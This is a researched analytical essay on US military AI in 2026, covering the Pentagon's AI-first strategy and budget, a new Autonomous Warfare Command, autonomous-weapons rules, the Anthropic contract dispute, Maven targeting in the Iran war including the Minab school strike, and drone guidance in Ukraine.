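Each project has one leader, who reports progress every month and had until 9 July 2026 to demonstrate a first version with military users. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three projects of its own to follow them.

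The rules on data may matter more than the projects. The strategy lets the Pentagon's chief AI office order the release of any department data to a cleared user with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a request has seven days to justify itself to the undersecretary for research and engineering. Delay now counts against an office, which could previously protect its data by doing nothing. If the rule works, it should ease the problem Grossman and Goldman described, in which separate organisations own the computers, the models and the work.

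Hegseth wants the Pentagon using the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made a supplier's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for future purchases. He also told programme managers to insist on designs with replaceable parts and documented connections, so that another company can add or replace a component without the main contractor's help. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI risk losing funding.

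Of the seven, GenAI.mil was meant to reach the most people. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 to offer generative AI models to its three million civilian and military staff, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure how much people use its systems and how the systems affect missions, and said future funding should depend largely on the results. Because use is much easier to measure than effect, a chatbot that a million people use to edit emails could look more valuable than a tool that helps 200 analysts find submarines.

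### Is delay riskier than imperfection?

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what people intend. He told officials to settle trade-offs over risk as if the country were at war and to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and contracting. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not set by law.

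The Pentagon argues that AI is now a race and that moving slowly also causes harm, because troops go without tools that could have protected them. "Speed wins; speed dominates," Hegseth said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He wants to give systems to operators early, collect their comments within days and update the systems faster than the enemy can adapt, rather than test them at length before they enter service.

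This method finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a model mistakes an ambulance for a military truck once in every 1,000 sightings. The chance that it makes no such mistake in 300 trial sightings is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 percent. Testers would need about 3,000 sightings for a 95 percent chance of catching the fault. If the Pentagon replaces the model every month, they would have to show each new model about 100 ambulances a day. Automated tests can run through thousands of stored pictures in an afternoon, which solves much of the problem for ambulances but does little to catch faults that nobody has thought to test for.

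Releasing software early and fixing it often is probably the right approach for a chatbot that drafts supply requests, since a person can correct a bad draft. The argument is much weaker for software that helps choose targets, but the memorandum applies the same principle to both.

Some checks remain. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, points out that the board cannot waive a statute and that the defence law for fiscal 2026 sets its own binding rules on AI. Programme managers have to satisfy both the board and the law. The Pentagon is also still writing procedures. Its chief information officer approved guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026).

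### The 2027 budget

The administration asked Congress for almost $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). It requested $54.6 billion for DAWG alone, about 240 times the $226 million the group received the year before.

However, the administration requested $53.6 billion of DAWG's money separately through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax measures by a simple majority. Without a reconciliation bill, DAWG could be left with $1 billion. Breaking Defense noted that this would still be four times its previous budget, but less than 2 percent of the planned amount. Marks said he was most concerned about getting nothing and losing momentum.

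Congress's regular defence bills do not fill the gap. According to Federal Budget IQ, the House and Senate armed services committees in June backed about $1.1 trillion for the department in their versions of the annual policy bill, but neither addressed the administration's $350 billion reconciliation request. The House Appropriations Committee, whose bill would provide actual money, included $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a task force on drone defence, MeriTalk reported. In late October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) described the reconciliation bill's passage as still in doubt.

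When a member of Congress asked Hegseth how he would pay for DAWG if the bill stalled, he offered no backup plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems", meaning the most advanced and expensive ones, according to the same magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Buying fewer large ships might be sensible, but it would be a mistake to buy fewer of the long-range anti-ship missiles that proved so important in the CSIS war games.

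The administration's request left 98 percent of DAWG's money to the less certain of two routes through Congress, while keeping most funding for the existing military in the regular budget. A department that put AI first might have funded DAWG through the regular budget and left more of the existing military's funding to the less certain route.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The American military separates preparing forces from using them. The services, such as the Army and the Navy, recruit, train and equip people. Combatant commands then take forces from all the services and use them to fight. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would do some of both. Peniston (2026) counts it as the 12th combatant command in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, and Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would also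 have "service-like authorities". US Special Operations Command is the closest precedent, because it has its own budget for equipment that only its forces need.

In the spring the Pentagon was planning a sub-unified command for autonomous systems, a lesser headquarters beneath an existing combatant command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a full command under a four-star general. Committee staff said that Ukraine and Russia had influenced the proposal by creating separate branches for uncrewed systems, Ukraine in June 2024 and Russia in November 2025. The senators also considered a new military service but chose a command, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

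Hegseth's argument for the command is close to the third premise of the AI-first case, that military software and equipment have to change constantly. He said Ukraine's lesson is that a military needs a system built for adapting, not "that one type of drone wins wars". He wants to put the people who buy drones together with those who use them, and to give units near the front more control over the money. A unit's request usually goes to its service's headquarters, then to a programme office and a contractor, and a unit with a jamming problem can wait years for an answer.

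A team called Project Agincourt is planning the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who is on leave from the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft. In an open letter in October, they promised to judge success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution, and added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

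Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France eventually won the war.

West and Strasiser's memorandum of 30 November sets four main deadlines:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
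- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's buying powers and its service-like powers.
- 7 January 2027: send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, meaning that a first version of the command can start work.

Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. The Senate committee's bill would provide it, along with special powers over testing and "limited acquisition authorities" to buy drones from online marketplaces, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). These provisions will take effect only if the committee's version of the annual policy bill becomes law, Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. If Congress passes nothing, West and Strasiser expect Hegseth to delegate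 powers he already has. He could probably create a headquarters that way, but he could not give it money that Congress has not provided.

The services have said little against the plan in public. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that the services' civilian heads joined Hegseth on a panel about it on 14 October, and that he said each service would set up its own component of the command. The services still have reasons to be wary, because the command would need people and money they now control. A Senate staff member told reporters of a "long debate" inside the Pentagon over whether to centralise uncrewed systems at all. The committee's answer was to centralise first and return training and equipping drone units to the services later.

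That compromise makes some sense. One command could end the confusion Marks saw in Alabama by choosing common equipment. But a drone boat has to work with a fleet and a small quadcopter with an infantry platoon, and the services know more about fleets and platoons than a single command would. The new career fields may therefore be as important as the headquarters. Horowitz's theory implies that the hardest part of a military innovation is changing what officers get promoted for, and a drone specialist who can't reach senior rank has good reason to leave.

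Critics outside the Pentagon think the command would add bureaucracy. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, notes that Hegseth wants to cut the number of four-star generals by 20 percent but is now adding one. In the same article, which Common Dreams republished, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned that people with a stake in the command would keep it going after it was no longer needed. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, replies that one command would standardise how every service uses uncrewed systems. Grazier's objection is a good reason to doubt that the command would ever hand its work back to the services, though it applies to nearly any new organisation.

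### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Maven and much of the January strategy, became the Super Intelligence Office. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI beyond human ability, but the new name does not mean that the office has such AI. According to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), the new name does not change any AI regulations. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

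The loss of public information matters more than the name. By late November the office's website listed only two officials, Stanley and his deputy. The Pentagon would not confirm who ran Maven, and an anonymous source told DefenseScoop that the previous director had left and several other senior jobs were empty. A former military official said that a lack of openness creates a real risk of someone misusing AI. The January strategy had promised "single accountable leaders" for its projects. Hegseth presumably knows who they are, but Congress and the troops who rely on the software would struggle to hold unnamed leaders accountable.

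### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons has not publicly changed, although Trump has ordered an update. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 directive. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed vehicles with people on board.

Under the directive, the undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a weapon both before development and before fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The undersecretary for research joins them for the first review, and the undersecretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A working group that includes the Pentagon's lawyers and its testing director supports the process.

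On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. That period ended on 3 September. The Pentagon's website still has the January 2023 version, so the revision is either late or not public.

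A week after the order, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth warning that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it uses the directive and which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have delayed useful weapons or stopped dangerous ones.

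Updating the rule does not necessarily weaken it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for revising the definitions because there is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. Trump's order, however, aims to remove barriers.

The defense secretary must notify Congress of any waiver under the directive within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. This gives Congress some protection against the Pentagon bypassing the review without its knowledge. But if the Pentagon narrowed the review so that fewer weapons needed it, there would be fewer waivers to report.

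The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would instead extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who calls this a "big change". It would address Davidovic's concern that software can shape a decision long before anyone fires, and could bring systems like Maven under the directive. The bill would also create a system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

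### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also led to a lawsuit over who sets the limits on military AI. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military work. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

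Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from the court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

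The Pentagon's stated reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and the contractor was Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or "kill switch" for Claude.

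Each side has a serious argument. A military can't easily plan around a tool whose supplier may object halfway through a campaign, and elected governments normally decide which lawful operations to conduct. But Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. "Any lawful use" also leaves a lot to the Pentagon's discretion, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main limits on them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

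Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based its two designations on different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch did not rule out this risk, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Hegseth's strategy strengthens this point, because installing new models within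 30 days gives every AI company the Pentagon uses a regular opportunity to change how its software behaves.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its views on AI safety. The judges agreed that those views are protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

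The exclusion leaves the Pentagon without one of the leading American developers, even though the department wants the newest models within a month. Officials at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, have argued that they need the company's Mythos model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court rules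 otherwise.

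## What have recent wars shown about AI in combat?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put AI first. The war was the largest combat test so far of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. Maven probably let American forces prepare strikes faster and with fewer staff. No good public evidence shows that it made the strikes more accurate, and Iran was still fighting in late November. In Ukraine, much simpler AI helps cheap drones reach their targets despite jamming, but people still choose most of the targets.

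### How Maven arrives at a target

Some of Maven's targets are new detections by computer-vision models, which can misclassify a lorry as a launcher. Others come from records of sites' locations and purposes that intelligence agencies have built up over years. These records can be wrong because a building has changed since anyone last checked it.

According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. Some of the intelligence about the targets was years old.

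People still do much of the work that follows. Planners consult lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, as the Ukrainian news site Hvylya explains. A specialist called a weaponeer picks the munition, such as a bunker-buster for a buried facility. Other staff combine the targets into a war plan and divide it into orders for aircrews, usually about two days ahead.

Much of the time Maven saves has little to do with AI. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in March that staff used to move target information by hand between eight or nine systems. A shared database without AI would have removed some of that work. Stanley (2026) made a similar point to Congress in May, writing in *Written Statement for the Record* that the best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow".

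Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, was not very accurate in the latest public Pentagon figures. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data showing that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since. Even a model that is right 60 percent of the time can be useful if analysts have enough time to check what it finds, because it can go through far more pictures than they can.

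### Maven's record before 2026

The US military first used Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. One of the few early strikes with a known link to them took place in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third lost his right arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software still worked as designed, because it correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside.

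Shabibi also studied Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017. But the finding counts against claims that AI was already making strikes safer.

The US military first publicly acknowledged Maven's role in specific strikes in February 2024, after it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped find the targets.

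The most favourable evidence from these years is Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. To learn how the Army and its suppliers had built Maven, her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They did not run a controlled test of Maven's performance, and they left out details of its use because it was an operational system. Satellites, computers and networks also improved a great deal after 2003, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

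The study is more convincing on how quickly soldiers and developers could fix problems together. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. The developers worked in 90-day cycles, timed so that they could test the latest changes in regular exercises.

Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually let a unit make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to attack or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds. That is enough time to reject an obvious mistake, but not to find out what has happened to a building since its last inspection.

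### What does the figure of 13,000 targets measure?

In his statement to Congress, Stanley wrote that Maven and a second data system had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in Iran. The forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day over 38 days, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

The figure is the number of targets that American forces attacked. It doesn't show how many of them AI found, how many the strikes destroyed, or how many were what the planners thought they were. Maven's contribution could have been anything from proposing a new target to displaying one that an analyst had found years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up a little under two-fifths of the total.

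Strike figures from the 2003 invasion of Iraq make it hard to accept CSIS's description of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By the Numbers*, the US Air Force's statistical summary of the invasion, lists 19,898 aim points struck in about a month, or more than 600 a day, long before Maven existed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one target, such as an airbase, can contain many aim points, and most of the 2003 strikes supported troops on the ground. The number of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and bombs, not only on analysis. AI's clearest contribution was probably to reduce the staff and time that each strike needed.

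Officials give different accounts of how much time AI saved, perhaps because they are describing different tasks. In one passage of Stanley's statement, targeting timelines fall "from days into seconds"; in another, the time needed to coordinate targeting across the Middle East falls from weeks to hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI could turn hours and sometimes days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop. People involved in an internal review told Bloomberg that work on target lists had gone from hours to minutes. A computer can search a database in seconds, but a lawyer can't review a strike that fast, and the Pentagon has not explained which steps its figures include.

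The Pentagon has been more precise about how much its staff used Maven. Classified use rose by 89 percent from one month to the next, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026), and at one point users got through about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) in a day. That is about 400,000 tokens for each of Maven's roughly 50,000 users, more than a civilian who uses AI heavily to write code would get through. Staff plainly found the software worth using, but the Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use had produced.

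General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Congress that the MQ-9 Reaper was perhaps the war's "most valuable player", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*. The Reaper is an older drone that costs tens of millions of dollars, and trained crews fly it by satellite link. AI may have helped analysts review its video, but its success owes little to autonomy.

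### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Iranian officials said the strike killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Some early reports gave at least 175 deaths.

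The mistake seems to have begun with an outdated record. The building had once been part of the base, but a fence had separated them for about a decade. The New York Times (2026) reported that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it sent data to Central Command. An analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.

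Bloomberg's sources, all anonymous, said Maven then included the site among its recommended targets (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school. By late November, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

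Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Their view conflicts less with Bloomberg's account than the headline suggests. People failed to correct the record, and there is no sign that Maven misread an image. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven turned the false record into a recommendation for staff who had hundreds of other targets to prepare. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is most dangerous when people are in a hurry.

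A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and were not stray shots at the base next door (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This fits the explanation that planners relied on an old record. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a second strike that day, which killed 22 civilians at a sports centre and in a residential area in Lamerd. The State Department told CNN that the Trump administration did not find the report credible.

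American forces made similar mistakes before they had this software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One error therefore can't show whether AI has made targeting better or worse. That would require a count of how many of the 13,000 targets were wrong, and a similar count from an earlier war.

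Speed is a problem even if AI leaves the error rate unchanged. If one target in every 1,000 is wrong, a force that strikes 13,000 targets in 38 days will make 13 mistakes, about one every three days. If it took a year to strike the same targets, it would have about four weeks after each mistake to find the cause and check the remaining targets for it before the next one.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. He told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that AI could speed up errors if it simply copied what militaries already do. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that would prevent civilian harm, so companies don't provide them.

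Software could have helped in Minab by flagging every target that nobody had checked for several years and comparing its label with recent satellite images. A model that recognised a playground at a supposed naval facility could have flagged the site for an analyst to recheck. Stanley's argument that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes is plausible, but the Pentagon would have to design its software and staffing for that purpose as well as for speed.

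### Did more strikes bring the intended result?

Cooper told Congress in May that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, and rejected reports that Iran still had most of its missiles and launchers, according to the Miami Herald. He cited more than 450 strikes on ballistic missile storage and systems, and about 800 on drone units and their storage. The New York Times reported that Iran had since regained access to many of its missile sites. Cooper called such reports inaccurate, according to NTD.

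Outsiders can't settle that argument, but the war did not end as Washington had hoped. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son took over. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 7 April but continued to exchange fire. According to O'Connor, Iran was still attacking American forces in November, along with the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Iran did not need most of its old arsenal to keep tankers away.

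By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Faster targeting had helped the United States get through the list sooner, but the war had not ended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Part of the difficulty was physical, because AI can help an analyst find a tunnel entrance, but the military still needs a weapon that can reach what is inside. Defense One's *'Everybody is going underground'* (2026) reports that Cooper asked Congress in May for more money to attack buried targets.

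Critics argue that the Pentagon has a history of overstating what new technology can do. Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, write that after the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb was enough for one target. Congress's auditors found that the air force had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target it destroyed. An advocate of AI could fairly reply that no targeting software can achieve a political goal that bombing can't. The Iran war is therefore strong evidence against measuring success by the number of targets, but only weak evidence that Maven is a bad tool.

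### Drones and machine guidance in Ukraine

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In February 2025 they reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Ukraine therefore needed an average of 2.5 to 5 drones for each hit, and most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them.

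By the same estimate, small drones still accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. An army can afford to lose most of its drones if each costs a few hundred dollars. Very few of the drones had any machine guidance at the time, so their success came mainly from low prices, mass production and skilled pilots. Artillery also helped by forcing Russian troops to keep moving or take cover.

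A drone pilot often loses the video feed in the last few seconds of flight, when the drone may come within range of a jammer on the target or drop so low that a hill or trees block the radio signal. Pixel-lock software, which keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen, is most useful in those seconds. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Kateryna Bondar estimated that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

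If guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, it is good value. A $500 drone that hits 15 percent of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. At 75 percent, the military could pay up to $2,500 per drone without paying more per hit. But Bondar relied heavily on people involved in Ukraine's drone programme, and drones do better against tanks in open fields than under trees, so 75 percent is probably closer to the best case than to the average.

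Software that finds targets by itself has done worse. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Software can follow a tank that a pilot has pointed out much more easily than it can spot one under a net.

Opponents quickly develop countermeasures. Pixel-lock can't help if a more powerful jammer cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, and a net can stop a drone however well it steers. In March 2024 the researcher Daniel Patt told Congress that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit about 70 percent of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6 percent after six weeks.

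Some of the best ways to counter jamming need no AI. In 2024 Russian troops began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine soon did the same. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. But it adds weight, limits range and can snag. Machine guidance avoids these drawbacks. It is one of several useful responses to jamming and is not the reason drones matter in Ukraine.

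### Would these findings apply to a war with China?

Maven's savings in staff and time would carry over to a war with China only if its networks survived. Early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. China has many more missiles than Iran and is better at attacking satellites and communications. The Pentagon is planning small portable data centres that can work without a connection, but a unit that is cut off would have to rely on increasingly old information. Reapers would also be much less useful near China's coast. They are slow, and the Air Force lost some even over Iran.

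The lesson of Minab applies directly to targets on the Chinese mainland. American planners would again depend on records that agencies had compiled over many years, in a much larger country where buildings often change hands. Staff targeting ships at sea would instead need fresh detections, which appear from the 2024 figures to be least reliable in bad weather.

The number of targets hit would be a better measure of success in a war over Taiwan than it was in Iran. An invasion can't succeed without ships, so each troop ship the defenders sink brings them closer to stopping it. But the United States would probably run out of long-range anti-ship missiles before it ran out of ships to attack, as it did in the war games. Faster targeting would then only use up the missiles sooner.

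Rapid adaptation might matter less at the start of a war over Taiwan than it has in Ukraine. Russia learned to counter a new shell within six weeks, but a landing on Taiwan could succeed or fail sooner than that, and both sides would begin with the software they already had. Constant updates would become more important if the war lasted for months.

Machine guidance in the last seconds of flight should transfer best to a war between the United States and China, because it works without a network or data centre and both sides could use it.

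## Does an arms race in military AI make war more or less likely?

Whether the competition makes war more likely depends more on which weapons the two countries put AI in than on how much AI they build, because the same machine guidance that would help a Taiwanese drone hit a landing craft would help a Chinese drone hit a launcher on Taiwan. Weapons that can only sink ships near Taiwan's coast should make an invasion less tempting, but systems that could destroy the other side's missiles and headquarters in the first hours of a war give both governments a reason to shoot first. Research on past arms races is too disputed to show which effect is stronger.

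### Is it an arms race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that the competition in military AI is not an arms race. He described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with mostly civilian uses, rather than a weapon. He also applied a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that definition, two rivals of roughly equal strength both raise military spending abnormally fast, in response to each other rather than to domestic politics. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget, which Scharre thought far too little to count as an arms race.

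Total military spending did not meet Wallace's test in 2025 either, based on estimates from SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks such spending. The changes in the table are adjusted for inflation.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending in 2025 | $954 billion | about $336 billion |
| Change from 2024 | −7.5% | +7.4% |
| Change from 2016 to 2025 | +11% | +62% |
| Average change per year since 2016 | +1.2% | +5.5% |
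| Share of the economy in 2025 | 3.1% | 1.7% |

American spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as US spending. China's increase was its largest in a decade, but the military's share of the economy was the same as its average since 2016, so the military budget has grown about as fast as the economy.

The 2027 budget could change the American figure. The administration asked for $445 billion more than the year before, which would be the largest increase since the Korean War, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. But $350 billion of the total depends on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful. Without that money, the increase would be about 9 percent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. Even if Congress approved all of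 it, only the United States would be racing unless China's spending also grew faster.

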